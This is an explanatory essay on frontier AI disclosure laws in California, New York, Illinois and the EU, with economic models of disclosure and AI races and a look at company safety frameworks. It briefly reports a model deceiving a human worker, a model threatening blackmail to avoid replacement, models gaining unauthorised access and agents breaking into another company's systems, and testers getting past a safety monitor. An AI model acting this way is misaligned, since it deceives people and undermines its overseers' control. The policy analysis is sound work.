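# Keeping AI companies honest and transparent as a foundation for responding to future AI threats

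## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI systems. They hold most of the evidence about what those systems can do and how they go wrong, and governments and the public see mainly what the companies publish. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried to narrow this gap by requiring the companies to disclose information about severe risks. The three American laws also forbid false statements about those risks, but they postpone harder decisions, such as whether to keep a dangerous model off the market, until officials have better evidence.

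California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) calls such a company a *frontier developer*, and New York and Illinois have adopted its definition. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

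As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token of training data. A parameter is a number that training adjusts, and a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with one trillion parameters therefore reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

SB 53 addresses *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of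 its developer or user. Bias, job losses and copyright disputes fall outside the definition.

### What only the developer can see

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can probe it, and many researchers do. Outsiders have more trouble learning what happens before release or inside the company, or what its records contain.

A developer tests a model during training and again before release, so its staff can know what the model does months before almost anyone else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes two findings from such tests. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a human worker to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. In the other, Anthropic's researchers let a Claude 4 model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer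 in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. The public knows about both episodes because the companies disclosed them in documents issued with the models, though no American law required them to.

A company can also use a model internally long before customers get it, or without ever selling it. Its engineers may let the model write code, run experiments or operate the company's own computers. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger the public report that a release does.

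Near misses are even harder to see from outside. Suppose a model obtains a password nobody gave it, and an engineer notices and cuts it off. There is no victim to complain, and the only trace is in the company's logs. SB 53 would usually not require the company to report this, because most of its categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

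Much the same is true of security failures. A model's *weights*, its trained parameters, are valuable because anyone who copies them has the model. A developer has strong commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet, and SB 53 requires it to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

Last, only the developer can readily tell when it has departed from its own policy. A company may publicly promise to run a certain test before each release, then run only half of it to meet a launch date. Outsiders cannot detect this from the published promise.

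Employees see all of this, and some have objected. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which complained that the companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter, including this complaint, while considering an earlier bill.

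### Three aims and three audiences

People who call for "transparency" in AI often want several different things. Distinguishing them helps because a law can secure one without securing the others.

*Transparency* means information reaches someone outside the company. *Honesty* means that the information is true and does not mislead. *Accountability* means someone can impose a consequence on the company, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract.

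A developer could publish two hundred pages about a new model but report only the tests that went well. The company would be transparent but not honest, because the report would mislead readers even if every sentence were true. Another developer could be honest with a state agency in a confidential filing while the public learned nothing. An attorney general with ample power to punish false claims can do little without evidence of one.

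SB 53 addresses transparency and honesty in separate clauses. It requires large frontier developers to publish certain documents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a company's own safety framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which can reach one million dollars per violation. The list of required disclosures matters so much because the false-statement rule applies only to what a company says, and a company that says nothing violates SB 53 only if another clause required it to speak.

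Publishing the information gives it the widest reach, so researchers, journalists, customers and rival companies can all compare a developer's claims with what it does. But publication also reaches people who might misuse the information. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, as long as they describe what they removed in general terms, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

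Companies can give a government more detail in confidence than they can publish. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use of models, and both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and aggregated. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments of internal use public, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the change among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Because outside experts cannot check the confidential summaries for errors, the office needs staff who can.

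Auditors get closer than other outsiders to a company's internal information. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they will see unredacted versions of what a company publishes, although the company may make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. In one respect they will see more than the state does, because the company may redact the audit report before giving it to the authorities. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result.

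### From promises to laws

The companies started with promises that carried no penalties of their own. In July 2023, seven of them made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety testing and information sharing. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024 with Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that the bill would have required safety protocols before training began, a way to shut a model down completely, yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next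 attempt, SB 53. As SB 53 moved through the legislature, it lost a requirement for audits starting in 2030, and its maximum penalty fell from ten million dollars to one million. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York took a similar path. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to 30 million dollars for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The amendments amount to a new law, since the New York State Senate's *A. 9449* replaces the original article with a text that follows California's for long stretches, drops the ban and lowers the top fine to three million dollars. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations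 (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version also leaves out audits and whistleblower protection but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Descriptions of RAISE from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what New York will enforce.

Illinois then brought back the audits, one of the provisions that critics of SB 1047 had fought. Its bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the yearly independent audit the most significant difference from the other two states' laws.

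The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI and has a chapter for *general-purpose models*, those that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out basic duties for every provider of these models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A company with 20 billion euros of turnover could be fined up to 600 million euros, which is at least an order of magnitude larger than any penalty in the American laws.

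| Regime | Who is covered | Duties | Authority | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); most duties fall on large ones (also above $500 million revenue) | Safety framework; transparency report; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; false-statement rule; whistleblower protection | Cal OES receives reports; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2026 |
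| New York, RAISE Act as amended by A. 9449 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Safety framework; transparency report; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; false-statement rule; registration | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | All the duties in California's law, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General, who also sues | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
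| EU, AI Act rules for general-purpose models, as listed by the European Commission | All providers of general-purpose models; further duties for models with systemic risk | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: also notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reports, among others | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

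### Who counts as a frontier developer

Lawmakers want their laws to apply to companies whose models could be dangerous. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model could be before it exists, so the state laws use computing power and revenue as rough stand-ins.

Computing power works well as a legal threshold because developers must plan for it and so can know in advance whether the law will apply. SB 53 counts the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward), so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its work into stages. The rule is less clear when a company takes another firm's published model, already close to the threshold of 10^26 operations, and pushes it over with a little training of its own. The law counts changes to "a preceding foundation model" without specifying whose model that has to be.

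A more serious weakness is that methods improve. If a developer gets the same capability from a tenth of the computing power, its model is just as dangerous, but the law no longer covers it. California's legislators concede in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

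The revenue test leaves a different gap, because a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the most powerful models in the world without counting as a large frontier developer. In California, it would have to publish only a basic report on each release, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not lie about catastrophic risk or punish an employee for reporting a danger. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. The main penalty clauses in all three state laws also cover only large frontier developers, so the laws provide little means of enforcing the duties that smaller ones do have.

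Legislators have tried other measures. SB 1047 combined a computing power threshold with a training cost of more than 100 million dollars, and MultiState describes a similar pair of tests in New York's original act, which the amendments replaced with California's. Training gets cheaper as chips improve, so the same training run can fall below a cost threshold within a few years. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at 100 million dollars, before amendments raised it to 500 million. The EU sets a lower computing threshold and ignores revenue. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* gives the threshold for presuming systemic risk as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and says that a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching it or reasonably foreseeing that it will.

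California has a weak procedure for keeping its definitions up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It has to consider whether a company can tell beforehand if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. But only the Legislature can change the definitions. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but amendments removed that power.

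Outside checking matters because only the developer knows how much computing power went into a model, and others can only estimate it. A company that quietly decided it was below the threshold would file nothing, and to outsiders it would look the same as a company with no duty to file. New York and Illinois partly address this through registration. Large frontier developers there must file a statement with the state naming their owners and a contact person, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. The fine for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day, or 365,000 dollars over a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that brings a company within the rule.

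## Why ask for information before imposing stricter rules

A legislature worried about dangerous AI systems can restrict them now, with little evidence, or spend a few years collecting better evidence and then restrict them if necessary. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it mostly take the second approach. People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate have supported it, though not all for the same reasons.

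### The case for information first

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047 before and after its veto. Their joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), starts from what they agreed on. Neither knew how fast AI would advance, and the largest companies now rarely published their research, so the public could not sensibly debate rules for systems it knew nothing about. Lawmakers might pass ill-informed laws that did harm, or fail to act when they should. A company might even build a system capable of changing the world that was known only to its staff and a few senior officials. Kokotajlo and Ball thought transparency was "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win broad support.

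They proposed four measures. A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without revealing how it achieved it. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its reasons for believing those models won't cause a catastrophe, though no regulator would have to approve those reasons. Finally, employees would get the whistleblower protections drafted for SB 1047. California has since enacted parts of this proposal, but a developer there still doesn't have to announce a new capability in a model it uses only internally.

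*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, looks more closely at what counts as evidence. It borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety. The dilemma is that measures based on limited evidence may turn out useless, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. The evidence is already clear for some risks, such as scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. It is growing but disputed for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts' estimates of when such harm could arrive range from a few months to decades.

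Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harm. Under this approach, which they call "trust but verify", governments rely on the companies' expertise and independent parties check the companies' claims. They also count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, so governments don't have to wait for casualties before acting. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

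Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued for disclosure as an interim step, because agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop. Anthropic considered rigid government standards counterproductive because test methods go out of date within months. It wanted the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each model, a *system card* that summarises its tests and safeguards. Several companies already did both voluntarily. A law would stop them from withdrawing these disclosures as their models became more powerful, and would make it illegal to lie about following the framework. Anthropic's support is weak evidence that these duties are demanding enough, because such a law would place little burden on it and would bind rivals that disclosed less.

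Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and Timothy Fist had earlier made a more practical argument, after a series of workshops with academics, companies and civil society groups. They argued that most strict duties were not yet ready to become law because the field had no mature methods of managing these risks, the agencies had little expertise, and a heavy burden would push developers to build systems just outside the rules. But they thought a registry of large models was feasible immediately, and that the office running it could start building the expertise the government lacked. Developers would first report which tests they ran, and regulators could later make the useful ones compulsory.

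A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defended the approach again. By then, models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report still presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, but only as a "critical first step". It calls on California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

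The agreement between these documents is less independent than it looks. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California and Carnegie reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California group and helped write the Carnegie report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI.

### Why companies don't simply volunteer the information

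If customers prefer safer products, the safest companies should want to prove how safe they are, and no law would be needed. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument precise in 1981. They showed that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will voluntarily reveal its quality, a process called *unravelling*.

Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its score and can prove it, and buyers pay one dollar for each point they expect. If no company discloses its score, buyers expect 50 points and pay 50 dollars. Companies above 50 do better by disclosing their scores. Buyers now know that the silent companies score between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25 dollars, so those above 25 disclose their scores too. This continues until buyers assume that any silent company scores zero.

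Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind this result, and several of them fail badly for frontier AI.

One assumption is that companies know their own quality. AI developers often don't, because no set of tests covers everything a model can do. Suppose that a quarter of the companies in the example have run no tests. Buyers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad score or has none, so they will pay about 33 dollars for its product. Every tested company that scored below 33 will then stay silent. Half of the silent companies will be untested and would score 50 on average, and the other half will be hiding scores that average about 17.

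According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling also fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence a company holds and the company can't prove that it has no more. For example, a developer that publishes ten clean test results can't prove that it isn't withholding an eleventh result.

Disclosure also has to be free or nearly free. If it costs 10 dollars in the original example, companies whose products are worth less than 20 dollars gain nothing from it. A company with a product worth 20 would be left with 10 dollars, which is what buyers pay for the average silent product. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost prevents full disclosure only if it outweighs the benefit. For an AI developer, the costs include lawsuits, stricter regulation and help to competitors, and the benefit may be small. Customers who buy a model to write software benefit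 from its speed and accuracy. If someone else uses the same model to make a pathogen, most of the victims will be people who had no part in the sale, so customers have little reason to pay extra to reduce that risk.

Even customers who care may respond too crudely. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that full disclosure depends on an audience that can adjust its response by small degrees. If buyers in the example pay a fixed price and buy whenever they expect a score of at least 40, the average score of 50 is enough for them to buy from every company when none discloses its score, so no company has to disclose. A regulator that can only permit or ban a model is similarly limited in how it can respond.

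Competition can give companies more reason to withhold information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race to build advanced AI is likely to promote secrecy. Dranove and Jin mention that sellers with good results may still withhold them for fear of having to publish worse ones later. They also mention that a whole industry may stay silent, as cigarette makers did, if disclosure would frighten customers away from all its products.

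*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes Microsoft's February 2023 release of Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them. The paper also quotes legal guidance that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid creating evidence as well as to hide it.

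A badly designed disclosure law can give companies more reason not to look for problems. Dranove and Jin describe two earlier papers showing that when it costs money to learn about quality, a company that must publish everything it finds may choose to look less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. If a law required AI developers to publish their test results but didn't require them to run tests, everyone could end up knowing less than before.

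### How good the monitoring has to be

Even if companies do start sharing information, whether it was right to delay stricter rules for it depends on how often it leads to action.

Say there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of AI system is severely dangerous. If it is, and nobody acts, it causes 100 units of harm. A strict rule prevents all of that harm but imposes a burden of 10 units, whether or not the danger is real. Monitoring imposes a burden of 1 unit.

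Doing nothing costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, and imposing the rule now costs 10. Monitoring first means paying 1 and imposing the rule only if the monitoring reveals a danger. Let q be the chance that a real danger is noticed, truthfully reported and acted on in time. The average cost is then

1 + 0.2 × (10q + 100(1 − q)) = 21 − 18q.

The loss is 3 with perfect monitoring and 21 with useless monitoring. Monitoring first leads to a smaller loss than imposing the rule immediately only if q is above 11/18, or about 0.61.

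That is harder than it sounds, because three things must all go right. Someone has to notice the danger, the company has to report it truthfully, and the government has to act before the harm occurs. Each step has to succeed about 85 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, since 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.61. If each succeeds only 70 percent of the time, q falls to 0.34 and the average cost rises to almost 15. That is worse than the immediate rule but much better than doing nothing. Monitoring beats doing nothing once q passes about 0.06. Two people can therefore accept every number in the example and still disagree about SB 53, if one compares it with having no law and the other with SB 1047.

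The choice also depends heavily on the probability of danger. If it is 5 percent, the immediate rule is a poor choice, and monitoring beats both alternatives once q exceeds 0.22. If it is 50 percent, monitoring beats the immediate rule only if q exceeds 0.91, which requires about a 97 percent chance of success at each step. So the argument for waiting weakens as signs of danger accumulate, including the incidents that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

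Existing monitoring has gaps. SB 53 requires companies to report stolen model weights only once someone has been hurt, so an honest company may say nothing while the thief still has time to use them. Governments are also slow. After the veto of SB 1047, California took more than 15 months just to start monitoring.

The example leaves out false alarms. If monitoring also triggered the rule in a quarter of the cases where there was no danger, the average cost would rise by 2 and each step would have to succeed about 90 percent of the time. The example also leaves out harm that occurs before the warning. If a real danger always did 20 of its 100 units of damage before anyone could act, each step would have to succeed about 92 percent of the time. Other omitted factors favour monitoring, because a rule written now might fail to prevent the harm, and a rule written later could be cheaper and better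 aimed. A legislature can also combine the two approaches by imposing a few strict duties now and collecting evidence about the rest.

### Delay and substitution

Casper and colleagues worry that demanding evidence can be a way to put off regulation indefinitely, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies showed. Several members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, arguing in part that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper and colleagues think the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. Industry also influences the debate. They report that one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had commercial affiliations that the article did not list.

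Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because they produce the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government institute for AI. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted several more.

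So this objection supports laws like SB 53 and becomes a problem only after they pass. A legislature can always ask for one more year of reports, but that would be harder if lawmakers had stated in advance which findings would justify which measures.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce the risks they disclose. A developer could accurately report a severe risk and still legally release the model, unless it had promised otherwise in its own safety framework. Disclosure could then replace safety duties, particularly if Congress made SB 53 the national standard.

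Supporters reply that disclosure is only a first step, and that nobody yet knows how to write the stricter rules. Toner and Fist made this point about mandatory testing, since there was no agreed set of tests to require. But they thought rules against model theft were nearly ready, because existing standards for secure software would largely apply. By their reasoning, gaps in knowledge justify delaying some strict rules but not all of them.

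Companies fear the opposite, that disclosure will lead to stricter regulation and more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that it might if lawmakers find the information persuasive, but they see no reason to keep a democratic society from knowing about the products it uses.

### Whether openness speeds up a race

Information about AI companies also reaches their competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which knowing about competitors makes disaster more likely.

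In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

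When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore lets the leader win only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 over a rival that hates to lose (*e* = 1), the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. A team that could not see how close the race was would not have this reason to cut safety.

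The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Full enmity (*e* = 1), μ = 2 | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but AI companies can't remain completely ignorant. They test their own AI systems, and rivals can test those systems once they are on sale. The realistic comparison is therefore between the last two rows. Of those two, public knowledge is more dangerous when enmity is high, but it can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters much less than risk-taking.

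The model also assumes a single race with one decisive winner, in which nobody can respond over time to what a rival does. It deals with knowledge about capability, whereas much of what disclosure laws require concerns precautions. The objection applies most directly to Kokotajlo and Ball's first proposed measure, announcing new capabilities. They suggested that a government institute could keep the company anonymous, but rivals would still learn that somebody had succeeded.

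When the race goes on for years, secrecy can be the greater danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each set their development speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, which is below the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this by *pacing*, where both advance only at speed *g*. Each is tempted to go faster, because better models bring in more money and take some from the rival. But a firm may hold back if it expects the rival to notice and start racing too.

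Suppose a rival sees a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag of *L*. A firm that breaks the pace can race unseen for that time and build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is low, pacing fails with even the shortest lag, while if the danger is high, it holds however long the lag is. At intermediate levels of danger, it holds only if the lag is short enough.

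In an example with invented figures, safety advances at half the full speed of development. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 40 percent a year and cuts its rival's at a rate of 20 percent, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If being ahead of safety carries an 11 percent yearly risk of disaster, the firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is shorter than about six months. If the risk is 15 percent, they can sustain it with a lag of up to about three years.

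In this model, openness widens the range of conditions in which restraint is possible but doesn't guarantee it, since mutual racing remains a stable outcome at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside the company and follows its unreleased progress. AI companies now release model after model and watch one another closely, so their situation resembles Fudenberg and Koh's game more than a single race. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues would matter more if companies came to believe that one final breakthrough would settle everything.

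### Burdens without proven benefits

Even light duties take up staff time and expose a company to penalties, and no one has shown that they prevent catastrophes. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to do much of what such laws require. They add that a company mistakenly covered by a registration rule would face some extra paperwork. They offer arguments but do not measure the costs. In the invented example, if monitoring cost 5 instead of 1, each of the three steps would have to succeed about 94 percent of the time.

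Economic theory offers the sceptics some support. Dranove and Jin report that when sellers keep quiet only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose costs society more than it gains. This is a weak objection to SB 53, since AI developers have several other reasons to keep quiet. A more troubling finding in their review is that companies that must report on one aspect of quality may improve it and neglect the rest. A developer that must publish its tests for biological weapons might put less effort into dangers that no law requires it to report.

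Some critics fear that regulation will mainly protect the large companies already in the market. SB 53 eases this concern by exempting smaller developers from most of its requirements. If compliance cost a large developer 5 million dollars a year, a hypothetical figure chosen to be high, that would be less than 1 percent of its revenue. Nobody can yet put a number on the benefit, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and California has not published its first annual report on incidents.

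## Published safety frameworks and the duty to keep to them

Many of the duties that SB 53 places on a large frontier developer depend on a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The framework explains how the company looks for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to have one and keep to it.

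### The parts of a framework

A framework starts with a list of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do the work of AI researchers.

For each risk, the company sets one or more *capability thresholds*, which describe the model abilities that trigger extra precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

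Nobody can test this by letting a volunteer build a weapon, so developers use indirect tests. OpenAI, for example, gives its models laboratory instructions that contain deliberate errors and compares their answers with scientists' answers.

The framework then sets out safeguards for models that reach the threshold. For the weapons threshold above, Anthropic promises to run programs that block dangerous requests and answers, exempt only trusted users, and protect the model's weights from theft.

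Finally, someone has to decide whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide and then inform the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They need both bodies' approval if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence along with the company's leadership.

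### From a test result to a decision

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws.

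OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced flaws, carry an attack through from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill:

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
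| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 attacks on simulated networks | 8 succeeded | 12 succeeded |
| Consistency | Flaws in real web applications | 87% | 90% |

OpenAI had decided that the older model was not consistent enough to count as High, and that the newer one passed all three tests. The difference on the consistency test was only three percentage points, or about three attempts out of 102, since OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each.

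Passing the tests did not prove that the model had reached the High threshold, because the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and stop an attack. The model also solved none of the complex attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

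OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also screened conversations with an automated monitor, restricted accounts that repeatedly asked for risky help, and required heavy users of risky functions to prove their identity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Testers working for OpenAI had found six techniques that reliably got past the monitor, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. The group still approved the safeguards. OpenAI argued that such techniques are hard to discover, and that it could detect the people who used them and fix the weaknesses. That may be right, but the decision rested on the company's own view of what was sufficient.

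The next threshold up is "Critical". OpenAI applies it to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, even before the release, a significant number of research projects involving Astra stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. The framework was probably only part of the reason for this caution, since OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

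### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with frameworks, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. It has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them;
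- choosing safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased weights;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out these procedures;
- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

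The law requires a developer to describe what it does on each subject, but doesn't set a minimum standard. For example, a developer must explain its thresholds but can set them as high as it likes.

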